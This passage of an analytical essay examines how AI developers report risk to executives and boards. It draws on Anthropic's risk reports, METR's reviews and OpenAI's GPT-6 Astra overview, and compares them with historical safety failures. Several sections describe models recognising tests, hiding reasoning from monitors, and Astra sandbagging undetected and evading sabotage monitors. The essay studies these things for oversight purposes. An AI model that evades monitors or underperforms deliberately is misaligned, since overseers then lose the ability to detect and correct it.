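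In ordinary cases the directors have a smaller role. Specialists write the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and this feedback, make the decision, and then send all three to the board and the trust. The directors can therefore read the critics' objections even if the executives weren't persuaded by them. But they see them only after the decision, so the feedback helps them hold the executives to account more than it helps them decide.

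At least 200 employees also receive the report without redactions. Before July, all staff with regular clearance did. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. That is understandable, but it leaves fewer people who could notice that something is missing.

The August 2026 report disclosed a safeguard failure that no test of a model would have revealed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A developer could have tested these filters every week and got excellent scores without learning that part of the traffic bypassed them.

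In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi admits to having been wrongly sceptical of these reports at first. Anthropic had revealed alarming things it didn't have to, and thezvi was moderately reassured, assuming the company wasn't leaving out the worst. A written argument still requires that assumption, because the developer chooses what to include.

### The European Union's version

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it for a Safety and Security Model Report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. The two kinds of report cover many of the same topics, but they differ in who reads them and when.

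| | Anthropic's Risk Report | EU model report |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every three to six months | When the model goes on the EU market, with later updates |
| Outside recipient | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Outside evaluators | Full review required only in some cases | Their reports, or reasons for having none |
| Conditions under which the argument would fail | Not specifically required | Required |

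The EU's version is clearly better in the last row. It requires developers to justify their view that the risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If a developer writes that its argument depends on the model being unable to recognise tests, and testers later find that it can, readers of the report know that whether the risks are acceptable is an open question again. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain how it will keep monitoring the risks, but not to name the findings that would overturn its conclusion.

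The code also asks for at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can show an official at the AI Office what "limited hacking ability" looked like in practice, though five are too few to establish a failure rate. Random selection also makes it harder for the developer to present only favorable examples.

But the public sees little of this. If a developer's argument to the AI Office has a flaw, the office has to find it without help from outsiders like the blogger who caught xAI breaking its own limit.

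### METR's three grades

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. It used the same method in October 2025, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and in its May 2026 review of the claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. For each major claim, METR asks three questions:

- Analytical rigor: does the reasoning support the claim, and does the developer represent the strength of its evidence fairly?
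- Adequacy of information: has the developer explained its evidence clearly, or could it easily clear something up by sharing more?
- Agreement: does METR believe the claim, on the basis of this evidence or any other?

METR grades the first two questions. The grade is "sufficient" if METR found at most minor issues. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without changing METR's view of the main conclusion, and a "critical" issue would make METR substantially disagree with that conclusion. These are METR's results for three of the claims about Opus 4.6, slightly shortened.

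| Claim | Rigor | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR therefore agreed with the first claim and the last but not with the step between them, for two reasons. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, on the theory that a model would automate AI research first, but hadn't argued for this. And ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic speedup, which could happen if, for example, a model did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. METR also thought the survey of 16 employees provided little evidence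 about the overall risk.

METR thought the conclusion was right but the evidence for it inadequate, which would have been hard to convey in one grade. "Agree" would have suggested that Anthropic had made its case, and "significant issues" could have suggested that METR considered the model dangerous. A grade in the middle would have been worse than either, because it would have wrongly suggested that METR was half convinced.

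METR agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Nobody had those months of experience when Anthropic released the model in February, so METR's "agree" is a judgment about the model. The grade for reasoning is a better guide to whether Anthropic's report had shown that the risk was very low.

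Even that grade is slightly too generous. METR acknowledges that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers hadn't reassured it. METR defines a critical issue by its effect on the conclusion, so reassuring evidence from outside the report can raise the grade for the reasoning inside it. A reviewer could avoid this by grading the reasoning first, as if the report were the only evidence.

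### What the sabotage reviews add

In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It "mostly" agreed with two of Anthropic's three supporting claims, including the claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. But METR thought that even if this claim was true, it might not help, because a model might conceal a bad motive almost instinctively, with no complex reasoning to detect.

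The most useful part of that review happened before publication. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that this had happened only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the extent might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

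This would have been unlikely with a scorecard. METR could ask the question because Anthropic had written out an argument that relied on the model's reasoning being readable. Anthropic's first answer seems to have been an honest mistake. Between METR's drafts, the number of significant issues also fell from six to three and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine, largely because Anthropic fixed them. The check was limited, however, because METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers but had interviewed only one by publication.

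METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assesses the argument about Opus 4.6 whose sub-claims are listed in the table above. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the sub-claims weak without more analysis. Its main worry was that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so there might be more. As in the later review, METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

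METR accepted the overall conclusion in all three reviews. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether a reviewer who always agrees adds anything, particularly since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement to get access, and Anthropic mainly wanted to remove sensitive information, but it also kept a general veto while the process was a pilot. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions.

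A veto over publication can distort the record even if the company never uses it, because reviewers know it exists. If the company does use it, the public sees only the favourable reviews. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that it was doing the review, so people would have noticed if none appeared. A company would also be unlikely to choose the published text, since METR calls the evidence inadequate in its summary. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

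### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's Risk Report, published in August, is 186 pages long. On misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims. It also says its argument could fail if models are better at acting covertly than it believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or change suddenly as they grow. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

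Laying out the claims this way lets outsiders examine how they fit together. Claim 3, for example, is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, attempts to deliberately train misaligned models, the training process, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic describes the misalignment as "unlikely" in two of these and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

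Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 4, or 20%, and each argument cuts the odds to a third. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 324, a probability of about 0.3%. If they all depend on the same assumption, together they may lower the odds little more than one argument would, which would leave the probability at nearly 8%. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment seem to share an assumption, because both would look reassuring if models were good at hiding their goals. That possibility is first on Anthropic's list of limitations.

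METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic again had the power to veto the review, and again made no redactions.

METR had much better access for the part on automated research, and reached a more awkward verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Here too, readers need both findings, because a summary that gave only the low risk would leave out that the models may have crossed the threshold.

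The public can't check how METR reached its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but it admits that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. An outside review, like an internal memo, can therefore pass on a conclusion without the uncertainty in the evidence behind it.

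How much outside review is required also depends on whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic must get a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model above that threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Below the threshold, a review is required only if the trust asks for one. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In a recent filing, it said it "may imminently meet" the part that concerns dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

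### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence less than two years earlier.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both. Even so, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that it had completed the work.

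The ministry's project team then had to settle the remaining hazards. It rated the one that later proved fatal "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without properly reading BAE Systems' reports. Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the safety case felt like paperwork.

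The Nimrod safety case gives serious reason to doubt that written arguments will prevent false closure. The engineers' table marked hazards as "Open", but the finished document was itself reduced to the fact that the Nimrod had a safety case. This was partly due to concealment. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately kept from its customer how many hazards were still open, though the adviser could have found this out by reading the reports.

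Haddon-Cave concluded that safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety", but he recommended reforming them rather than abolishing them. He said they should be short, easy to understand, and written by people who know the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because people who write a *safety* case start by assuming the thing is safe. Anthropic's reports do use "risk" in their name, but the August one is 186 pages long. An executive who can't read all of it will read the summary, and will see a phrase like "low" instead of the argument.

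### Does arguing for safety blind people to danger?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

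The medical students who heard a wrong diagnosis asked as many questions as the others but more of the wrong ones, much as Leveson would predict. METR's reviews also fit, since the flaws METR found in Anthropic's staff survey, including its answer options and follow-ups, mostly made the model look safer than the evidence justified. The reviews are weaker support than they seem, because a reviewer of a safety argument looks for overconfidence and will naturally find more of it than undue caution.

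Defenders of safety cases have mostly replied by changing the method. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose building the case out of defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Confidence then depends on how many defeaters the writers have identified and removed, not on how much favourable evidence they have gathered. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby similarly call for an active search for doubts and counter-evidence. These defenders concede a lot to Leveson by accepting that an ordinary safety case needs safeguards against its writers' bias.

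Anthropic has adopted some of this. Its policy commits it to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and its stress testers have the job of finding fault. But the list of defeaters can include only doubts that somebody thought of and was willing to write down. The question about training pressure in 2025 was on METR's list, but Anthropic first answered it incorrectly and corrected the answer only after METR asked again.

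Another reply is that AI developers don't have a better option yet. Leveson's hazard analysis works well for aircraft and chemical plants, where engineers know a lot about how these systems fail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra's complaint, nearly the opposite of Leveson's, is that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, so Cotra thinks talk of outsiders "auditing" them is premature.

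A developer could address both complaints by writing its claims precisely enough to be proved wrong and giving a separate team the time, the access and the explicit job of proving them wrong. That team's full report would go to the board before the decision. Anthropic already has most of what this requires, but under its policy the board normally gets the criticism after the CEO has decided.

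## Formats that keep unresolved risks visible

Even a board that gets a full report from its critics will want a short summary. In many industries this is a risk matrix, a coloured grid of likelihood against severity, with red cells for hazards that need action and green cells for those that don't. Tony Cox, a risk analyst, showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can reliably rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. On a five-step scale, a 1% chance and a 19% chance of the same harm may both count as "very unlikely". A matrix can even give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

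The colours also seem to influence how people value risk reductions. In two randomised studies, Rita Proto and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between ways of reducing risks, or to state what they would pay for them, and found preliminary evidence that people overvalue a reduction that moves a risk from one colour to another. People who were good with numbers were, if anything, more prone to this, so executives' numeracy may not protect them.

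A grid also has no cell for "nobody knows". The devices below each try to make room for that answer.

### Ranges in place of single figures

Staff may leave out a score's range of plausible values because they fear looking incompetent, and older research partly supports that fear. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, about a third of participants in one early study felt that discussing a range made the government seem less competent.

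The best evidence comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Each saw a figure alone, with a range, or with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the fall caused by the sentence was statistically significant.

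Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. On the BBC site, readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem less certain but didn't reduce trust in it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for 10,519 people in twelve countries who read about hospital treatment for COVID-19.

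So staff who worry about their credibility should prefer "3%, range 1% to 6%" to "3%, though this is uncertain". But adding only the word "estimated" didn't make people see a number as any less certain. And when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of the uncertainty hardly changed, perhaps because they had no way to judge what counted as wide. Putting the range beside a safety limit gives readers that context, since they can see whether the range crosses the limit.

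These experiments measured ordinary readers' trust. None tested whether a range leads an executive to ask for another test or delay a product, and no experiment on real executive decisions seems to have tested this either.

### A certainty rating beside each finding

A range doesn't show whether the test was any good. Kerr and colleagues call doubts about the quality of the evidence "indirect" uncertainty, and people usually express such doubts as caveats or a rating.

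Many medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of each finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for flawed studies, conflicting or imprecise results, signs of unpublished studies, or evidence about patients or treatments other than the ones in question. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. A similar rating for an AI test might read "low certainty, because attackers use longer conversations than the testers did".

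The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees. Where it can estimate a probability, it also uses fixed phrases, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked 223 volunteers what such phrases meant in sentences from an IPCC report. The volunteers typically took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%. Giving them the official definitions helped little, but putting the numbers in the sentence itself worked better.

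Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) found that GRADE-style ratings were poor at predicting which medical estimates would hold up as new studies arrived.

Decision-makers can also see a low rating and proceed anyway. In a 2014 study of World Health Organization guidelines, Paul Alexander and colleagues examined 456 recommendations made with GRADE. The panels had called 289 of them strong, and more than half of those relied on evidence the panels had rated low or very low. Some of these recommendations may be sensible, since doctors sometimes have to act on poor evidence when a patient could die. The study is about as close as the research comes to real decisions by senior people. It has no comparison group, so it can't show what the panels would have done without the ratings, but it does show that making a doubt visible doesn't always stop a panel from making a strong recommendation.

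### An open-issue register

An open-issue register is a maintained list of unresolved hazards, each with an owner, a status and a condition for closing it. Unlike a rating, which describes the evidence on one day, the register tracks a problem over time.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, keeps a public register of this kind for its safety recommendations. It can mark a recommendation "Open—Unacceptable Response" if an airline or regulator is doing too little, and "Closed—Unacceptable Action" if the board has given up on getting a better answer. The register is hard to game because the board, rather than the organisation that has to do the work, sets each status, and because it can close an item without recording the problem as solved. The board reports that recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations, but nobody knows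 how many they would have adopted without the register.

A register fails when people mark a hazard as closed without fixing it. NASA's system for tracking space shuttle problems included damage to the booster's O-rings. In December 1985, a manager at Morton Thiokol asked NASA to close the item. An entry dated January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch, recorded it as closed, though the joint still had the same fault. A register also fails if nobody reads it, as happened with the Nimrod's open hazards.

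A short register can also be a bad sign. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compiled something like a register for the whole field, matching unsolved problems to the people best placed to work on them. They warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers don't yet understand it well enough to describe what is wrong.

Someone independent therefore has to check the list. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve developers they assessed at 0% for involving internal auditors, who would be the obvious people to check whether a closed item met its closing condition.

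### A list of what nobody tested

People tend to underestimate what a list leaves out, such as the coverage gaps in a scorecard. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for causes such as the battery and the fuel system, and a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures in the last branch. Another group saw the diagram with several major branches removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but people put it at 14%. Professional mechanics also allowed too little for the missing causes.

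A line for "other risks" is therefore nearly useless. To restore the missing branch, staff have to name the specific gap, such as "We didn't test conversations of more than 50 messages." The list should cover risks with no test, such as emotional dependence before OpenAI built a test for it, and conditions the tests left out, such as other languages.

The main weakness of this device is that staff can list only the gaps they know about. Automated tools have a similar limit. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that gathers published test results for language models into a standard form and scores how complete the reporting is. It covers only what developers and testers have published, so a model's reporting could be complete for every test that was run even if nobody ran an important one. The system also doesn't judge whether a score is good enough for a given use.

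### The STREAM checklist

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, and it asks for several of these devices at once. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria. Many concern ordinary good practice, such as stating the number of questions and how human experts scored. Four are especially useful against false closure:

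- Give an uncertainty measure for each score and the number of times the test was run.
- Describe what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether anyone recorded this before testing.
- Report how long the safety team had to consider the results before the release.
- Summarise notable disagreements and how the company dealt with them, or state that there were none.

Under the last criterion, a developer can't meet the standard by leaving out disagreement. In the accompanying model answer, three of eight team members object to the risk rating, each for a different reason. Developers can withhold sensitive details if they show them to an independent body that publicly vouches for them.

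Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three failed to meet the same seven criteria, including the one about what would have changed the conclusion.

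A missing detail about a test can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, in which the model must find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a developer could meet every criterion with a test that measures nothing important. The study covered only three reports, and its scores depend on the judgement of three people who had helped write the standard. Nobody has yet tested whether decision-makers who get a STREAM report choose differently from those who don't.

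### Recorded dissent and the Iraq estimate

When specialists disagree, a summary can name the dissenters and give their reasons. The US intelligence agencies do this in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement on a major question. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons is a good test of the practice because it exists as a full text of about 90 pages, a short set of key judgements and a public paper. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks, and Congress voted on the use of force days after the public paper came out.

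The sharpest dispute was over nuclear weapons. Most agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence was inadequate and the tubes were probably meant for artillery rockets. Experts at the Department of Energy also thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges.

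| Version | The nuclear finding | What a reader learns about the dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Most agencies think Iraq is rebuilding its programme | The State Department's reasons at length, in an annex |
| Key judgements | The same, "in the view of most agencies" | Who disagreed, and the State Department's main reasons |
| Public paper | "Most analysts assess" that it is | That some specialists disagreed, but not which agencies they worked for |

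The dissent remained clear in the first summary, the *Key Judgments* (2002). It gives the State Department two full paragraphs and identifies the Air Force's intelligence director as disputing the claim that Iraq was developing small unmanned aircraft mainly to spread chemical and biological agents. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), says "most analysts believe" that the aircraft were probably for biological weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee later objected to leaving out the agencies' names, because the dissenters were widely regarded as the government's main experts on those questions. Without the names, "most analysts" suggests a safe majority, and readers can't tell that the Air Force disputed a claim about aircraft.

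According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee found that the public paper had also lost many hedges, such as "we assess that", so its judgements read as facts. Shortening the text may not fully explain the changes. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, the historian John Prados points out that a draft of the public paper dates from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate.

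The placement of the dissent also mattered. On page 24 of the full text, the agencies wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium. The State Department's view that the claims about African uranium were "highly dubious" appeared sixty pages later. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary, according to congressional aides who guarded the document. Bob Graham, one senator who did read it, voted against the war and later cited the dissents. His is only one vote, but it suggests that the dissent was useful to someone who saw it.

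A record of dissent also omits doubts that people never put in writing. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report, describes a State Department analyst who disagreed with the claim about unmanned aircraft but hadn't joined the Air Force's objection. The analyst thought the rush was probably the reason. Another pointed out that many readers stop at the key judgements. A CIA analyst regretted that the sentence about uranium had no caveat.

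Finally, recording dissent can't help when everyone makes the same mistake. No agency recorded an objection to the finding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the estimate gave that finding its highest confidence rating. Nobody found such weapons after the invasion. Even a summary that included every disagreement and a confidence rating for each finding would have led its readers to the wrong conclusion.

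### Pre-mortems

A pre-mortem is meant to bring out objections that people have kept to themselves. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 Harvard Business Review article. Before a project begins, the leader tells the team to imagine that it has already failed badly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, and the team reads them all out. At an AI company the prompt might be "It is June, and we have just withdrawn this model. Why?" A tester who feels that a model is slightly off can answer without opposing the release.

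Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. This often-repeated figure overstates the findings of the study it came from. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events such as an employee's resignation. People told to treat the event as certain gave longer explanations, with more concrete reasons, than those told to treat it as merely possible. The researchers measured the number and kind of reasons, not whether they were correct, and the difference came from certainty, not from whether people looked back or ahead in time.

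Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the pre-mortem by giving 178 people a university's plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. They assigned people to a pre-mortem, another way of criticising the plan, or a control group. All the methods made people less confident in the plan, and the pre-mortem reduced their confidence the most.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident, and the study couldn't show whether the pre-mortem groups found the flaws that would have mattered. Its participants also had nothing at stake. There seems to be no controlled study of executives who held a pre-mortem before a real decision, so the main argument for holding one is that it takes little time. An hour's meeting is worthwhile if it turns up one missing test and someone adds that test to the register.

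### OpenAI's one page on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it published a short *Safety overview* (2026) with seven points, each opening with a headline sentence. In five of them, OpenAI reports good news, for example that Astra is better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to trick into breaking its rules. Another covers Astra's Critical rating for hacking and the added protections. The remaining point, listed fifth, begins, "GPT‑6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol."

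Monitorability is how well people or other models can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to reveal bad behaviour in it. When OpenAI told it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI deserves credit for putting this in a headline sentence rather than only in the system card, because someone who reads only the seven headlines still learns that something got worse. OpenAI then softens it in the sentences that follow, saying that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

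These qualifications are fair, but the last one needs care. As evidence of better alignment, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A model that is better at avoiding notice could also receive fewer flags. This may weaken the evidence only slightly, since ordinary coding tasks don't tell a model to hide, but OpenAI doesn't connect the flag count to the ability to avoid notice, so readers have to.

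The page also leaves out how often Astra escaped the monitors, who is responsible for the problem, and what finding would make OpenAI restrict the model. OpenAI promises to keep investigating. An executive who read this page would know about the risk but have nothing to check in three months.

### Will the reader open the evidence?

Short formats usually point to longer documents, which help only if someone opens them. In September, *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) examined this choice in four AI models. The results are not evidence about executives, but they matter because companies increasingly let models make such decisions.

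Each model had to decide whether to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. It could first ask for safety evidence, sometimes at a price. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Tafveez built 900 scenarios that varied the probability and severity of a problem, the price of evidence, and how the evidence was presented, and ran each five times per model.

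When models were directly offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 asked for it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, every model always looked at the evidence when doing so took no points and created no further duties. When they had to give up 60 points to look, Opus did so 72% of the time and the others between 18% and 33%.

The models responded much less to probability. If any problem would make the launch fail, looking at the evidence first saves 150 points when there is a problem. That is worth an average of 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%. If looking deducts 60 points, a model should therefore look at 70% but not at 10% to maximise its expected score. Across the scenarios, raising the chance from 10% to 70% changed how often any model looked by at most 21 percentage points,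 though many scenarios had smaller deductions or harmless problems. Yet the models mostly explained their choices as calculations of expected value.

The setting was artificial, with stated odds and a single decision. Tafveez also didn't test whether a model would notice missing evidence that nobody had offered. A developer that lets models take part in release decisions could avoid much of the problem by making the evidence free to open, or by showing it to the model whether or not the model requests it.

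### One set of results in three formats

Suppose a company wants to know how often people can talk its new model into helping with biological weapons. It has decided in advance to accept a success rate below 5%. Its testers hold 200 conversations and succeed in 6. Four of the successes come in the 40 conversations longer than 50 messages. All the conversations are in English. One grader thinks that two answers marked harmless would have helped an attacker.

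With a **rating**, the executives see "Biological misuse: green". They can ask what green means and who chose it, but nothing on the page prompts them to.

**A score with a range** might read "3.0% of 200 attempts succeeded (95% range 1.1% to 6.4%; limit 5%)". Because the range crosses the limit, developers can ask how many more attempts they would need to tell whether the true rate is below it. If the rate stayed at 3%, about 300 more would bring the top of the range just under 5%. Developers still can't see from this format that long conversations are the problem.

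**A one-page brief.** They see the score and range, and below them this table.

| Open question | What staff know | Owner | Closes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the safeguards weaken in long conversations? | 4 of 40 long attempts succeeded, against 2 of 160 shorter ones | Head of safeguards | No more than 7 of 300 new long attempts succeed |
| Do they work in other languages? | Not tested | Head of testing | The same test meets the limit in the ten most used languages |
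| Were two answers graded too kindly? | One grader dissents; the total would be 8 of 200 | Outside biologist | The biologist has graded both answers without seeing the earlier grades |

Now the executives can ask about the decision itself. They might ask whether to cut off conversations about biology at 50 messages until the first question closes, or what happens if 20 of the 300 new attempts succeed. They might also ask how long real attackers' conversations are. Long conversations made up a fifth of the test. If they made up half of real attempts, the expected success rate would be

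0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.25% ≈ 5.6%

which is over the limit. The green rating was correct by the company's own rule, and it depended on a mix of conversations that nobody had checked against real use.

The brief can still create false closure, because its author chose three questions and could have missed a fourth, or set a closing condition that is too easy to meet. It also takes longer to write, and the head of safeguards may not want to be responsible for a question that could delay the launch.

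### Length, hedging, alarms and lawyers

Every device here makes the summary longer. A company can offset this by limiting the summary to questions that could change the decision. By that rule, the dispute over aluminium tubes belonged in the first paragraph on Iraq's nuclear programme, and a good deal of other material could have gone in an annex.

Habitual hedging is harder to prevent. If staff know nobody gets into trouble for adding a caveat, they will add one to everything, and readers will learn to skip them. The experiments with the word "estimated" suggest readers may do this already. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" verdict on Astra in August was more useful than most caveats because new security measures came with it. Staff who call something uncertain should have to say how uncertain it is or what would resolve it. This takes work, so it discourages caveats that are only for show.

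Hospitals have a related problem called alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, and of the roughly 12,700 heart-rhythm alarms that the researchers checked, 89% were false. Staff can't treat every alarm as an emergency. People would likewise stop paying attention to a register with forty permanently open items, particularly if every release went ahead regardless. The owner of the register should therefore remove items that no longer matter, recording the date and reason, and report how often open items turn out to be real problems. If none ever do, either the items are trivial or nobody is following them up.

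Company lawyers have a more serious worry, which is that a dated list of known hazards, with names beside them, is the kind of evidence a plaintiff would want after an accident. Staff who expect their words to be read in court may write "under review" instead of "the safeguard fails in long conversations", and the register will then cause the false closure it was meant to prevent. Since 2005, a US federal law has addressed part of this problem in medicine by keeping certain hospital safety reports out of most lawsuits, so that staff can report errors frankly. AI developers don't seem to have any comparable protection.

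Without it, a company has to weigh the legal risk of listing a hazard against the legal risk of leaving it out. Leaving a hazard off the list doesn't erase the emails about it or stop former employees from testifying, as OpenAI and BP both discovered. A list can also help the defence if it shows that the directors knew about a problem, assigned it to someone and restricted the product until it was solved. It will hurt the defence if the same item stayed open for a year while the company moved its closing date back every quarter.

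## Whether the format or the pressure to release decides

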